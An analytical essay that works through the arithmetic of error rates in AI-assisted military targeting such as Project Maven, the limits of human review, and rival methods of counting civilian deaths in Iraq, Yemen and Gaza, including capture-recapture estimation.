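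An error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per frame or per clip. Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the first algorithms processed every frame of video separately, so labels flickered on and off. Suppose that software mislabels a bush as a person in 1 percent of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second. If errors were independent from frame to frame, the false label would appear at least once in 26 percent of one-second clips (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 1 percent.

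Detection scores also depend on where the models are used. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, because people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. Long after the team had adapted Maven to Ukraine, it still made ten wrong detections for every square kilometre it assessed. The false discovery rate this produces depends on how many real targets are present. If Maven detected every real vehicle, a third of its detections would be wrong on a crowded front with 20 vehicles per square kilometre, and 99 percent would be wrong in a quiet area with one vehicle per ten square kilometres.

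The software's confidence rating can't replace a measured detection score. Defense One reported in 2021 on an experimental Air Force targeting program, separate from Maven, that was right about 25 percent of the time while rating its confidence at 90 percent. An officer who believed that rating would expect 30 mistakes in 300 detections and get about 225. A confidence rating becomes useful once someone has compared it with actual results in similar conditions.

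All these figures describe software that the Pentagon used between 2017 and 2024, and it has probably improved since then. In 2026 Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, put the baseline accuracy of AI in warfare at "30 to 60%" and said relying on it was not really different from indiscriminate targeting. Khlaaf made these claims in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interview about a report of the same name. The range is close to the old Maven scores, but Khlaaf did not say which systems or tests it came from. The comparison with indiscriminate targeting would hold if armies fired at whatever the software marked, so it depends on what happens between detection and strike.

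### Adding up errors along the chain

If a pipeline has five steps, each right 95 percent of the time, and a strike is right only when all five are, then about 77 percent of strikes are right (0.95⁵) and almost a quarter are wrong. This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that nobody catches any of them.

If the steps' errors are not independent, the pipeline is more accurate the more those errors overlap. If fog makes all five steps fail on the same 5 percent of cases, the pipeline is right 95 percent of the time. If the errors never coincide, they add up to 25 percent, and the pipeline is right 75 percent of the time. Five uncorrected steps at 95 percent can therefore give any result from 75 to 95 percent, and the 77 percent for independent errors is near the bottom of that range.

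Using Maven's 60 percent as the first step in this formula would be a mistake, because the formula assumes that every failure leads to a wrong strike. When software overlooks a tank, the usual result is no strike.

The formula also leaves out how people and software can work together. The next table uses Bloomberg's two scores as the shares of real targets found. It also uses two invented assumptions, that analysts and software each wrongly flag 10 percent of civilian vehicles and that their errors are independent.

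| Rule for going ahead | Real targets found | Civilian vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst flags it, without software | 84 percent | 10 percent |
| Either the analyst or the software flags it | 94 percent | 19 percent |
| Both the analyst and the software flag it | 50 percent | 1 percent |

Under the second rule, software that is worse than the analyst still helps to find more targets, but with nearly twice as many false alarms. Under the third, it removes nine in ten of the analyst's false alarms but misses half the targets. The same two scores can therefore lead to a cautious or a reckless pipeline, depending on which rule an army chooses.

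Requiring a person and the software to agree prevents fewer false alarms when both make the same mistakes. From above, a farm truck carrying a long pipe may look like a rocket launcher to both. If every false alarm were of this kind, requiring agreement would leave 10 percent of civilian vehicles flagged instead of 1 percent.

### What a reviewer catches

Admiral Cooper, who commanded the US campaign against Iran, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. That amounts to the third rule in the table if the human really judges the case. How much the review helps depends on its catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects. If 10 of 100 proposed targets are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of them leaves 5, and one who catches a tenth leaves 9. A second reviewer who also catches half would reduce the 5 to 2.5 on average, but only if the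 two notice different things.

Khlaaf argues that under the pressure of war, automation bias leads reviewers to rubber-stamp what the software recommends, but in the interview gives no measurement of how often reviewers catch errors. Kraus reports that Manson's book quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it sounds, because if 90 percent of the detections were right, a perfect reviewer would accept three in a row 73 percent of the time. To tell whether the officer was rubber-stamping, we would need to know what the officer did when a detection was wrong.

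The time soldiers have for each decision gives an indirect clue to the risk of wrong strikes. Since 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps has run at least ten rounds of Scarlet Dragon, a targeting experiment, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In these tests 20 soldiers with Maven handled a workload that took 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the army then set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* converts this to one decision every 3.6 seconds for the whole team. If 20 soldiers shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, more than three times as long as the officer B. spent on a name from Lavender. That might be enough to confirm that a shape is a rocket launcher, but hardly enough to establish who a man is.

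Speed can also undo the benefit of a better detector. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson as saying that the system went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 with language models, while the ability to cross-check them declined. Suppose a tenth of the proposed targets are wrong at either pace. If reviewers catch half of the errors at the slower pace, 50 wrong targets a day get through. If they catch only a tenth at the faster pace, 450 do. Cutting the software's error rate to 5 percent would still let 225 through at the faster pace.

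Armies could measure reviewers' catch rate in an exercise by slipping detections they know to be wrong into the review queue, much as airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers rejected 20 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 14 percent. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, because obvious errors, such as mislabelled clouds, would inflate the catch rate.

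A low catch rate could come from automation bias or from pictures that are hard to read. To find out which, the organisers would show the same pictures without the software's labels to a second, randomly chosen group. If that group recognised 60 percent of the planted tractors and the first group only 10 percent, the labels would account for the 50-point difference. If both groups scored 10 percent, the army would need better pictures, and more training about automation bias would achieve little.

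### Whether flaws feed on each other

So far the catch rate has been fixed, but an early mistake can change it. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, published in July 2026 by the civilian harm monitor Airwars with the AI Now Institute, tells a fictional story of how this might happen, using kinds of software that it says advanced militaries already use.

An army is watching a town in a neighbouring country. Software has flagged trucks at a disused community centre. A phone then enters the area and sends a message, and a program translates part of it as "launching soon", which triggers an emergency protocol. The analyst doesn't speak the dialect and the duty translator is away. Registration records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo, and a scoring system rates him seven out of ten, just enough to count as a member of the opposing army. Because the threat is supposedly imminent, the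 analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. A drone's software then identifies large boxes and men of military age, and the analyst concludes that an attack is urgent.

The most damaging link is between the translation and the three minutes available for review. A wrong translation adds a false clue and also cuts short the check that might have exposed errors in the other clues. For example, an army might handle 900 routine cases, 40 of them wrong, and 100 urgent cases, also with 40 wrong, since false alarms are a common reason for urgency. If reviewers catch half of the errors in routine cases and a tenth in urgent ones, they miss 20 and 36, a total of 56. Averaging the catch rate over all 1,000 cases gives 46 percent, which implies only 43 missed errors. That estimate is too low because errors are more common in urgent cases, where reviewers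 catch a smaller share of them.

The evidence against Christo is also weaker than it looks. About 30 percent of his Facebook contacts belong to the opposing army, he phoned members of it six times in two weeks, and cameras recorded him near one of its bases three times. All of this could be because he grew up in a garrison town, so the three clues may not be independent.

Airwars invented Christo, so the story can show that such a chain is possible but not how common it is. Khlaaf cites a real case that resembles part of it. The Associated Press found that Israeli software had mistranslated an Arabic word for a payment as "payload", which put people on a target list. Somebody noticed the mistake. The case supports Airwars' point that a translation error can affect later steps, and also the reply that later steps can correct earlier errors.

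Maven has sometimes detected people whom human analysts missed or were slow to notice. During an early raid, it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. On another occasion, American forces called off a drone strike they were about to launch because an analyst saw a shepherd walk into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. Manson also told NPR that the software sometimes picked out US Marines in the middle of a fight, so that commanders could fire without hitting them.

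These cases are good evidence that a pipeline with software can catch errors that people miss, but poor evidence of how often it does so. The shepherd test used footage where a person had already been slow, which favours the software. A fair test would also include videos in which the analyst was quick and the software detected nothing, or detected shepherds who were not there.

One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians killed in the Kabul drone strike of August 2021 would be alive if Google's resistance had not delayed the program. Another defender, recalling an American friendly-fire incident, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", according to Kraus. By Bloomberg's scores, the machine was worse than human analysts, at least at finding objects, though a later version may have overtaken them. The Kabul claim is plausible if the problem was that nobody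 saw the children in time. But the strike also rested on a belief about who a man was, and software that recognises a man and a car would not correct that belief.

To learn whether errors in Maven's pipeline mostly accumulate or mostly cancel, investigators would have to trace wrong strikes back to the detections they started from. Airwars and The Independent tried this with the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whom a US air strike killed in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. A spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. This is hard to reconcile with what the system's supporters told Manson, who relayed it to Hendrix. They argued that Maven could improve accountability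 because every piece of data in it carries a tag. If the tags work as they say, the military could look up which strikes began with a detection. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided is classified, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), so outsiders lack both the number of errors and the total needed to calculate an error rate.

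## Two counts of the same air strikes on Islamic State

Maven was first used in combat in December 2017. By then a US-led coalition had been bombing Islamic State (IS) for more than three years, with people choosing the targets without Maven. That campaign should provide the missing human baseline for AI targeting, but two estimates of how often its strikes killed civilians differ widely. By the coalition's own figures, one air strike in 157 in Iraq killed a civilian. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal 2017), a New York Times Magazine investigation, found that one strike in five killed civilians at the places the reporters visited.

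### What the coalition accepted

The coalition could learn of civilian deaths in two ways. After a strike, pilots and other staff looked at the footage. If a civilian car had driven into view just before impact, or the aftermath showed signs of civilians, they reported what they saw. Reviewers then studied the imagery and questioned the crew. Most of the deaths the coalition acknowledged were first reported this way. The rest were first alleged by monitoring groups, journalists or people on social media. Analysts then searched the strike log for a coalition strike at that time and place. If they found one, they reviewed drone footage, internal records and sometimes public sources.

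The coalition called an allegation "credible" if it judged that its strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. It rejected the vast majority of outside allegations, mostly because it had no record of a strike nearby or because the report was too vague about time and place. It did not routinely send investigators to the site, citing problems with access and security. The Pentagon still applies the same "more likely than not" test, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, and its assessors need a date, a time and a specific location to begin.

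"More likely than not" is a reasonable rule for a single case, but adding up the cases that pass it can give an inaccurate total. If 100 allegations each have a 40 percent chance of being true, about 40 are true, but the coalition accepts none. If each has a 60 percent chance, the coalition accepts all 100, and about 40 are false. Aerial video of a collapsed house rarely shows who was inside, so the coalition probably rejected true allegations more often than it accepted false ones.

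### How Airwars grades reports

Researchers at Airwars, a London monitoring group, start by collecting local claims of civilian harm from news outlets, other monitoring groups, residents' Facebook pages, martyrs' pages and video. They try to establish where each incident happened, then give it one of the grades in Airwars' *Methodology*.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The attacker has accepted responsibility |
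| Fair | Two or more credible sources, and a likely or confirmed strike nearby on that date |
| Weak | One source, often with victims' details and images |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who attacked or whether civilians came to harm |
| Discounted | Evidence that the dead were fighters, that someone else was responsible, or that no civilian was harmed |

The grades describe how much corroboration exists and can't be converted into probabilities. "Confirmed" depends on an admission, so an army that admits nothing has no confirmed cases, however good the evidence. The rules also vary between wars. Sources in Gaza rarely name Israel as the attacker because they take it for granted, so Airwars requires only one source there to name the attacker for a "fair" grade. Comparing the number of "fair" cases in Gaza and Iraq would therefore be misleading.

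The coalition eventually accepted that it had killed 1,417 civilians in Iraq and Syria. Airwars estimates that it killed at least 8,300, nearly six times as many. About five in six of the deaths in Airwars' minimum are mistakes if the coalition's total is right, or deaths the coalition missed or rejected if Airwars' minimum is right.

### A survey on the ground

Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tried to avoid this dispute by visiting every strike site they could find in three areas that Iraqi forces had recently retaken, including sites where nobody had alleged any harm. Counting the harmless strikes gave them a denominator, which a list of allegations cannot provide. The areas were Shura, a small town that many people had abandoned before the worst bombing; Qaiyara, a larger town; and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul.

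In each area they went from house to house and compared satellite images from before and after the strikes. They excluded buildings that ground fighting or demolition had destroyed. At each remaining site they interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of IS, such as weapons or the remains of fighters, and mapped known IS houses nearby. They checked every alleged civilian death with local administrators, security forces or health officials. This left 103 sites and 75 civilian deaths.

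Iraq's air force was also bombing these areas, so Khan and Gopal sent the coordinates to the coalition's air base in Qatar. Air Force analysts there compared them with the strike log and counted a site as a probable coalition strike if the log showed one within 50 metres.

| Sites included | Number of sites | Sites where civilians died | Share | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged strike | 30 | 6 | 20 percent | at least 21 |
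| Within 600 metres of a logged strike | 65 | 15 | 23 percent | at least 54 |

The wider limit risks including Iraqi strikes, but the log was too unreliable for the 50-metre limit. For example, it put the nearest strike 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. The rate hardly changes between the two limits, so the dispute over which strikes were the coalition's matters less.

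Chance cannot explain the gap either. With 6 harmful strikes in 30, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 8 to 39 percent, and even 8 percent is twelve times the coalition's rate. At the coalition's rate, we would expect fewer than one harmful strike in 65, but Khan and Gopal found 15.

### What one in five does not cover

The interval assumes a fair sample of the coalition's strikes, but the survey covered town centres and a city neighbourhood. Many of the coalition's 14,000 strikes in Iraq were in less populated places. A house-to-house survey would also find little trace of a strike on a car on an open road. Both problems make the survey's rate higher than the rate for the whole campaign.

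Data from Qaiyara provide a rough check on how much this matters. Khan told Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) that the coalition had announced about 450 strikes "near Qaiyara", meaning the whole district. The survey found 40 strikes in the town centre, 13 of which had killed a total of 43 civilians. If no other strike in the district had killed civilians, the rate would be 13 in 450, or about 3 percent. That is far below one in five but more than four times the coalition's figure. The true rate would be lower if some of the 13 were Iraqi strikes, but strikes elsewhere in the district probably killed civilians too, which would raise it.

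Other features of the survey probably made the rate too low. Khan and Gopal left out western Mosul, which may have suffered the most deaths. They also left out all strikes after a December 2016 rule change that let more commanders call them in. Gopal noted that a large tribe in the area had long worked with American forces, so the coalition had better informants there than in Anbar province. The families of IS members had fled or were in camps, so the survey missed any of their children killed in the strikes.

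Each of these biases has a known direction but an unknown size. The true rate for Iraq as a whole may well have been below 20 percent, but it seems very unlikely to have been as low as 1 in 157.

### Correcting for what nobody recorded

The detection probability connects a recorded rate to a true one. If monitors find half of all harmful strikes and record harm in 10 percent of strikes, the true rate is 20 percent. In a campaign of 1,000 strikes they would have recorded 100 harmful ones and missed another 100. So long as every recorded case is real,

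true rate = recorded rate / detection probability.

The next table applies this to the 89 deadly strikes that the coalition acknowledged out of about 14,000 in Iraq.

| Share of deadly strikes that the coalition recorded | Deadly strikes in total | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89 | 1 in 157 |
| Half | 178 | 1 in 79 |
| One in five | 445 | 1 in 31 |
| One in ten | 890 | 1 in 16 |
| One in 31 | about 2,800 | 1 in 5 |

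Khan and Gopal found failures at every stage an outside allegation had to pass to enter the coalition's tally, which makes it plausible that the coalition recorded only one deadly strike in 31. Somebody first had to report the deaths, and nobody reported those of two children, Riam and Daoud, whom a strike killed under a staircase in Qaiyara. Analysts then had to match the report to the strike log. They dismissed an allegation about a strike in Tabqa, Syria, because the nearest logged strike was more than a kilometre away, and admitted the strike only when Human Rights Watch sent researchers there. The assessors also had to believe the report. They found "insufficient evidence" of harm at an electrical substation in Aden, where at least 18 civilians had died and videos of wounded children were online.

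Finally, cases the coalition judged credible had to be added to its public count. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the Mosul home of Basim Razzo and his brother's house next door, killing Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Its assessors judged the allegation credible within six weeks, but the deaths stayed out of the public count for more than a year because of what a spokesman called "an administrative oversight".

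If each of these four steps worked three times in four, the coalition would record 32 percent of harmful strikes. If each worked half the time, it would record 6 percent. Pilots' internal reports would add to these figures, so every step would have to fail more than half the time to produce the one in 31 that the survey implies. This is another reason to think the rate for the whole campaign was below one in five.

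The survey also gives some indication of Airwars' detection probability. Khan found at least two certain matches in its records for the 13 deadly strikes in the centre of Qaiyara, or 15 percent. With so few strikes, the interval runs from about 2 to 45 percent, and Airwars would have been right to leave out any strikes by Iraqi forces. A single correction would not suit all incidents, because small ones are less likely to be detected than large ones. The strikes in Qaiyara killed about three civilians each, and local media are more likely to report a strike that kills fifty. Dividing the 8,300 deaths by 0.15 would therefore be a mistake, and it gives an absurd 55,000. Detection also depends on access. The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* warns that a low count in a brief, intense campaign may only mean that nobody could measure the harm yet.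 Where several lists of deaths exist, researchers can use capture-recapture, which estimates how many deaths all the lists missed from how much they overlap.

### Objections to outside counts

The coalition's former commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, argued in 2017 that reports of civilian deaths were "vastly inflated". He wrote that critics could not make the detailed assessments that the coalition did, and often relied on "scant information phoned in or posted by questionable sources". The Pentagon today makes the milder argument that media reports and interviews can be incomplete or wrong, and that its assessors also have planning data and intelligence that outsiders lack.

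These objections are partly right, because outside counts can be too high in several ways. Two outlets may report the same strike under different place names, so that it enters a list twice. Monitors may blame the coalition for an Iraqi or Russian bomb, or for an explosion that IS caused. Relatives may describe a dead fighter as a civilian, whether out of fear or because he was at home with his family when he died. Suppose that monitors list 100 harmful strikes out of 1,000, but 10 are duplicates, 10 were another air force's and 5 killed only fighters. The real number on the list is 75. If the monitors found half of all harmful strikes, there were 150 in total, and the true rate is 15 percent instead of 20. The correction becomes

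true rate = recorded rate × share of records that are real / detection probability.

False entries would fully offset the missed cases only if half the list were wrong. Airwars' grades are meant to keep such entries out. Chris Woods, its director at the time, told Khan and Gopal that Airwars' count for Iraq might well be far too low because local reporting was weak.

The monitors also reply that the military made the opposite mistake and counted civilians as fighters. The coalition had listed Razzo's four relatives among the IS dead. An informant had apparently confused the houses with an abandoned compound next door. A drone then filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days and recorded men opening a gate but no women or children outdoors. The analysts took this as confirmation, although women in Mosul seldom went out under IS rule and the drone filmed mostly in the afternoon heat.

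More than a month before publication, Khan and Gopal sent the coalition the names, photographs and witness contacts for every alleged death within 360 metres of a logged strike. The coalition did not answer, which makes it hard to believe that it rejected outside claims because it knew more. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who ran the air campaign from Qatar, was more open and told them that what the military saw from the air had to be combined with what people said on the ground.

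### Yemen in 2025

In a more recent campaign, the two kinds of count were close for some strikes but far apart on the total. In its 2026 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that US forces had killed 153 civilians in 2025, all in three strikes on Yemen during a campaign against the Houthi movement. For 2024 it had accepted two deaths, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A strike on the port of Ras Isa on 17 April 2025 killed 80 of the 153, and one on a migrant detention centre in Saada on 28 April killed 68. The figure of 68 comes from the Pentagon report's table. The report's text gives 47 killed and 68 injured at Saada, but only the table's figures add up to 153.

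The port was the intended target. US Central Command said at the time that it had attacked to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue (Associated Press, 2026). Judged only by whether it hit its intended target, the deadliest strike of the year was a success. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants investigators to examine both strikes as possible war crimes.

Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the group had referred all three accepted cases to the military. Airwars counted at least 84 deaths at the port, and the official count was 80. For the third strike, on a house in Sanaa, Airwars initially counted three or four deaths and the Pentagon counted five. This is good evidence that Airwars does not systematically exaggerate the toll of large incidents. Across the whole campaign, Airwars counted at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents.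 The Pentagon has accepted 68 percent as many deaths but only 10 percent as many incidents. The remaining deaths, about 70, are spread over 27 or more incidents with two or three victims each, which official assessments seem most likely to miss.

Fifteen other cases from Yemen were still open in February 2026. The campaign involved more than 1,000 strikes. If each incident was one strike, about 0.3 percent of strikes caused harm based on the cases accepted so far, 1.8 percent if the Pentagon accepts the other 15, and 3 percent based on Airwars' count. These figures are approximate because the port incident was a series of strikes.

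Official counts can keep growing for years. In the same report, the Pentagon accepts eight deaths from a ground operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in January 2018, after assessors interviewed witnesses and visited the site. They did neither for the three Yemen strikes, because the area was contested. According to Airwars, the Dutch government took four years to acknowledge the harm from one of its strikes for the coalition. An official rate published soon after a campaign is therefore likely to be too low, even if everyone involved is honest. One US official told The Intercept (2026) that the backlog from Yemen was a bad sign for the war in Iran.

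### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a programme to prevent, record and respond to civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to be completed by autumn 2025. The department set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and began building a shared database of civilian harm. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four, and that the database was on track for first use in October 2025.

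In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed major changes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the cuts went ahead. The department stopped funding the database, its steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the specialists left or moved to other jobs. Turse reports that the center's staff fell from 40 to nine. By autumn 2025 the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives. The cuts were not the only cause, since the inspector general also blamed slow hiring and weak oversight from before 2025.

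The inspector general warned that the department may be breaking its own policy, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that reviews were under way and rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law. Representative Adam Smith, a senior Democrat, told an Army leader, "You are in violation of the law", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Hegseth told Congress in May 2026 that no country does more to minimise civilian casualties, Airwars reports.

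Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported that Hegseth had overruled senior officers who opposed the cuts and that the Pentagon might restore part of the programme. Rose told Fadel (2026), in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, that a poll had asked top commanders to choose between cutting staff by 65 percent, keeping only a small central office, and eliminating the programme. They unanimously objected to gutting it. In September 2026 the United States sent no delegation to a NATO meeting on protecting civilians, part of an effort the country had helped to found, according to Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

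Meanwhile the center was developing an AI assistant to help staff analyse the civilian environment during operations. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce assessments by 97 percent. That figure does not measure accuracy. To check whether the assessments were right, the Army would have to compare them with what later happened to civilians, using the kind of records that the abandoned database was meant to hold.

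### Better than which humans?

Suppose a company proves that strikes planned with its software kill civilians 5 percent of the time. The software would look about eight times worse than people by the coalition's figure of 1 in 157, four times better by the survey's one in five, and somewhat worse by the 3 percent for Qaiyara district. The company or its critics could truthfully cite any of these comparisons.

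The mix of strikes also affects the error rate. Razzo's house was a planned target that the coalition had weeks to study. The coalition believed it was an IS headquarters, a type of target that required one of the highest standards of evidence. Other strikes in the same war responded to calls from troops under fire. If an army used software mostly for planned strikes and left the urgent ones to people, the software would appear more accurate even if it added nothing. A fair comparison would be between planned strikes made with and without the software, in places with similar numbers of civilians.

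Software may also prevent only some of the harm. In about half of the strikes in the survey that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal could find no IS target nearby, and many of these strikes seemed to rest on poor or outdated intelligence. In about a third, civilians died because they were close to a real target. If software had corrected every strike where they found no target and changed nothing else, the share of strikes that killed civilians would have fallen from 20 percent to about 10. Software that recognised targets better than humans would therefore at best halve the number of strikes that kill civilians, unless it also improved estimates of who was nearby.

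A claim that software is better can be sound even when nobody knows the true human rate. If the same investigators use the same methods on strikes with and without the software, they will probably miss a similar share of the harm in both. Suppose they find a quarter of the harmful strikes in each group, and record harm in 2 percent of strikes with the software and 4 percent without it. The true rates are then 8 and 16 percent. The investigators can correctly conclude that the software halves the rate without knowing the true rates, because the share they find cancels out when they divide one rate by the other.

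The undercount cancels out of a before-and-after comparison only if investigators find the same share of harmful strikes in both periods. Suppose they find a fifth of harmful strikes before an army adopts the software, and a twentieth afterwards because most of the investigators have lost their jobs. If the true rate of harmful strikes rises from 5 to 8 percent, the recorded rate falls from 1 to 0.4 percent. The Pentagon expanded its use of Maven while it was cutting the staff who assess civilian harm, so a fall in recorded harm since 2025 would be weak evidence that American targeting had improved.

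## Estimating the deaths that Gaza's lists miss

Investigators need the detection probability to correct a recorded rate of harm, and for the war on Islamic State they could only guess at it. They have a better chance of estimating it in Gaza, because statisticians can compare several lists that name the dead. The Gaza Health Ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, keeps the main list. Its toll had reached 74,808 by early December 2026, according to *Gaza death toll from Israeli genocidal war rises to 74,808* (2026), a report by the Palestinian news agency WAFA. The toll does not separate fighters from civilians.

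### How the ministry builds its list

Most of the names come from hospitals and their morgues. In *The Truth About Gaza's Death Toll*, the surgeon Sidhwa (2026) explains that hospital staff enter one code for a war casualty who leaves alive and another for one who dies. Field hospitals use a different system and send the ministry a spreadsheet.

Since January 2024, families have also been able to report deaths through an online portal. At first the ministry added these reports without vetting them, but a judicial committee has reviewed them since October 2024, according to the Washington Institute's *Assessing the Gaza Death Toll After Eighteen Months of War*. Relatives must bring two witnesses from outside the immediate family, whom a judge hears separately. The ministry also relied heavily on vaguer "media reports" between November 2023 and July 2024, but had dropped them by December 2024.

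The ministry's clean-up removed about 3,000 names between August 2024 and March 2025, and some news reports treated this as a sign that its figures were unreliable. A ministry official replied in the BBC's *Gaza health ministry denies manipulating death toll figures* that each new list had gone through more verification. Sidhwa describes how Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, checked the 1,079 children among the removed names. It found that 655 were certainly dead, 219 were probably dead and 33 were alive, and it could not settle the other 172. Even if all 172 were alive, about four in five of the removed children would be certainly or probably dead. The ministry's stricter rules probably made the names on the list more reliable but the list less complete.

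The list leaves out people who died outside a hospital if their families did not report the death or could not satisfy the committee. Spagat (2025), an economist who studies war deaths, makes this point in reply to a critic who found it inconceivable that tens of thousands of bodies still lay under the rubble. Some bodies certainly remain there. Anadolu's *Remains of 129 more Palestinians recovered from rubble in central Gaza* reports that crews with a single excavator took 53 days in autumn 2026 to search 39 buildings, where authorities had listed 233 people as missing. Some of those people may already have been on the ministry's list through a family report. The toll also excludes, by design, people who died of hunger or illnesses that hospitals could no longer treat.

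Outsiders have made some checks of the names on the list. Sidhwa was working at Nasser hospital when Israel resumed heavy bombing on 18 March 2025. The ministry attributed 22 percent of that day's 436 deaths to the hospital, or about 96, and Sidhwa found 92 in the patient records. Sidhwa attributes the gap to rounding, but this explains only part of it, since a rounded 22 percent means at least 94 deaths. A few deaths on other wards would explain the rest, because Sidhwa counted only patients who arrived dead or died in the emergency department. Israel holds Gaza's population registry, as Spagat notes, and could check the names itself. In January 2026 a senior Israeli officer told reporters that the ministry's figures were broadly accurate, but the army later said that this did not reflect official data, according to Daily Sabah's *Study puts Gaza death toll over 75,000, challenges inflation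 claims*.

### Two lists and their overlap

Capture-recapture began as a way to count animals. A biologist catches a batch of fish from a lake, marks them, releases them and then catches another batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for lists of the dead. Imagine a town where a hospital list has 600 names and a collection of obituaries has 400, with 200 people on both. The hospital list contains half of the people in the obituaries, so it has probably caught about half of all deaths. If 600 is half, the total is 1,200. In symbols, with *a* and *b* for the lengths of the lists and *m* for the number of names on both,

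total = *a* × *b* / *m* = 600 × 400 / 200 = 1,200.

The two lists together name 800 different people (600 + 400 − 200), which leaves 400 deaths on neither list. Because chance affects who ends up on each list, the 95 percent interval for total deaths is about 1,100 to 1,300.

That interval is valid only if everyone on the lists is dead, clerks match the names correctly, being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other, and everyone has the same chance of being listed. In each row of the next table, one of these conditions fails, but the lists still have 600 and 400 names.

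| What goes wrong | Names matched | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks overlook 50 real matches | 150 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Clerks match 50 pairs of different people | 250 | 960 | 1,200 |
| People on one list are more likely to be on the other | 200 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| People on one list are less likely to be on the other | 200 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Some deaths are harder for both lists to record | 260 | 923 | 1,200 |
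| 60 people on the hospital list only are alive | 200 | 1,200 | 1,080 |

All these errors except the last make the overlap either too small, which raises the estimate, or too large, which lowers it.

Matching records is difficult in Gaza because people spell the same Arabic name in several ways and obituaries often lack an ID number. In the health study *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict*, researchers used the usual remedy, searching the ministry's lists for each woman's ID number and, if that failed, for her name with its spelling variants.

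The row about deaths that are harder to record does not show a common situation, in which recording differs between identifiable groups. Say that 600 of the town's 1,200 dead lived near the hospital and 600 in a district that fighting had cut off. Near the hospital, the hospital list includes 480 and the obituaries 300, with 240 on both. In the cut-off district, the figures are 120, 100 and 20. Pooling everyone gives 600 × 400 / 260, or 923, which is far too low. Estimating each area separately gives the correct 600 for each. This method works if researchers can identify the groups that differ, but it fails for a group that almost no list could record, such as families who died together and left nobody to report them.

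### Three lists in Gaza

A third list lets researchers test whether the other two are independent. They can count how many people on the third list are on both of the others, only one or neither, and check whether the two overlap more than chance would produce. They then have to assume that the two lists are equally strongly linked among people who are not on the third list, and no data can confirm that.

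The estimate can depend heavily on which links between lists a model allows. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* used three lists that together named 69 people who had died by the end of February 2019. A model with no links between lists gave an estimate of 2 missed deaths. A model that linked two pairs of lists gave 16, with an interval of 3 to 127. The researchers averaged eight models, giving more weight to those that fitted better, and estimated 6 missed deaths and a total of 75, with an interval of 71 to 100.

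In 2025, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published a study in The Lancet that compared three lists of deaths in Gaza: bodies that hospitals and morgues had identified, deaths that relatives had reported in the ministry's online survey, and obituaries on social media. The researchers kept only deaths that relatives, a morgue or a hospital had confirmed, Jamaluddine told AFP in a report carried by The Journal. The lists overlapped little, which suggests that many deaths were on none of them, the NZ Herald explains.

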